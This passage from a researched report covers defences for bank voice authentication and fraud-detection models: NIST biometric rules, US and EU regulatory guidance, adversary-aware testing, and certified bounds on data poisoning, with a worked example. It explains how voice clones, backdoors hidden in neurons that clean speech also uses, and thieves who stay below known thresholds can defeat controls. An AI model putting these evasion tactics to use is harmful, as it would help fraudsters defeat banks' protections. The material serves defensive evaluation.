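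Hiding the similarity score makes it harder for a caller to improve a recording by trial and error, and limiting attempts helps even more. For the biometrics it allows, NIST sets a maximum of five consecutive failures, or ten with a check for fakes that meets its standard. After that, the service must delay each attempt by at least 30 seconds, and it must turn the biometric off after 50 failures in a row, or 100 with the check. Those limits would block an attack that needs thousands of queries on one account. They wouldn't affect a voice clone that passes the first time or audio prepared on a surrogate model. A customer with a bad cold might also be locked out without knowing why.

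### What the current rules require

NIST's guidelines rule out voice as a login factor: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." NIST's *Change Log* lists this as a change made in the 2025 revision. Other biometrics remain acceptable, but only together with a physical authenticator, and users must always have an option that doesn't involve biometrics.

The guidelines also require permitted biometric systems to accept at most one ordinary impostor in 10,000. Hong and colleagues' verifier ran at exactly that rate and still accepted many cloned voices, so testing a system against strangers doesn't show whether it can reject fakes. NIST has a separate target for fakes, which is to accept fewer than 7% of them.

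The ban covers US government services, so it doesn't require private banks to drop voice login, and it doesn't apply in Britain or Australia. It may still influence companies that want certification. The Kantara Initiative, an industry body, has published criteria for certifying services against the new revision, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

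American bank regulators are much less strict about the integrity of models and data. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators in April, replaced guidance from 2011. It describes validating a model before use, testing it on data from a later period, comparing its outputs with real outcomes and monitoring it afterwards. It also advises banks to try to understand the data behind models they buy. These practices would catch some poisoning, but the sections on validation and monitoring deal with ordinary errors and changing conditions, not deliberate data tampering.

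The guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", although the Federal Reserve notes that supervisors can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance excludes generative AI, such as a language model that summarises fraud alerts, and fixed rules, such as holding first payments for a day. The OCC, which regulates national banks, says in its bulletin on the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the agencies plan to request information about banks' use of AI.

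The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets binding rules for the security of banks' computer systems. In December 2025, Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, explained how DORA applies to AI. Its guidance isn't itself binding, but it treats AI systems like any other system under DORA and names manipulated training data as a risk, according to PayTechLaw's *AI in the financial sector*. Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026) lists access controls, logging and encryption among the expected measures. DORA focuses on data integrity, but BaFin also considers the quality of training data essential. This matters for fraud detection because a missed theft can have the wrong label even if the database is well protected and nobody has altered the record.

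### Testing against attackers who know the defence

BaFin also points banks towards tests that simulate data poisoning and evasion, according to QA Financial's *Europe's AI testing rules tighten as BaFin frames GenAI as resilience risk*. These tests are most useful if the simulated attacker knows the defence. A detector may catch an existing attack 95% of the time because of a particular flaw in the attack, which an attacker who learns about the detector can remove.

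Pruning deletes neurons that are rarely active on clean speech. Mohammadi and colleagues describe attackers who respond by building the backdoor into neurons that ordinary speech also needs, so the defender can't remove it without damaging the model. Paladini and colleagues' training on simulated frauds is more convincing because it still reduced losses, though by less, when the thief knew about the defence.

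The broad controls need the same scrutiny, because a thief who knows about a 30-day wait can start a month earlier, and one who knows the threshold for delaying a payment can stay just below it. A fair test would tell the simulated thief these rules, let him change his plan and count how much money he still makes. Some controls, such as requiring a key on the customer's phone, lose little effectiveness when the thief knows about them, because he still doesn't have the key.

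### What a certificate guarantees

No test can cover every attack, so some researchers try to prove a limit on the damage. Such a proof, called a certificate, covers all attacks within stated bounds, including ones nobody has thought of. Earlier certificates assumed that the attacker poisons a fixed data set before training starts. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) provides certificates against an attacker who watches the model learn and chooses each poisoned record accordingly. That assumption better fits a fraud detector that is regularly retrained.

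One of their examples is a running average, which changes with every new record:

θ′ = (1 − η − ησ)θ + ηz

Here θ is the current estimate, z is the new record, η is how strongly one record counts, and σ pulls the estimate towards zero to limit extreme values. Each record has a probability ε of being poisoned, and the attacker can give it any value up to a maximum m. If honest records average μ, the highest long-run average that he can produce is:

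((1 − ε)μ + εm) / (1 + σ)

Suppose honest payments average 50 euros, 1% of the records are poisoned and σ is zero. If the bank excludes payments above 500 euros from the calculation, the attacker can raise the average to at most 54.50 euros. If it allows payments of up to 50,000 euros, the limit rises to 549.50 euros, which is still mathematically correct but offers almost no protection.

Stronger protection reduces accuracy. With the 500-euro maximum and σ at 0.1, the attacker can raise the estimate by 4.10 euros instead of 4.50, but the estimate is about 4.50 euros too low even without an attack. Bose and colleagues choose such settings by adding the ordinary error to the guaranteed worst case, weighted by how much the worst case matters.

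The certificates cover only averages and simple classifiers that separate two classes with a straight boundary. Speaker verifiers and most of the fraud detectors described here are more complicated. The certificates also limit average harm over a long period, so one very large theft could fall within the guarantee. They don't cover input manipulation.

The guarantee also depends on the assumed share of poisoned records. One per cent may be a cautious assumption across all of a bank's payments, but a thief can supply a third of one customer's monthly history with ten transfers. Similarly, an intruder who replaces two of four enrolment recordings has poisoned half the data used to build a voiceprint.
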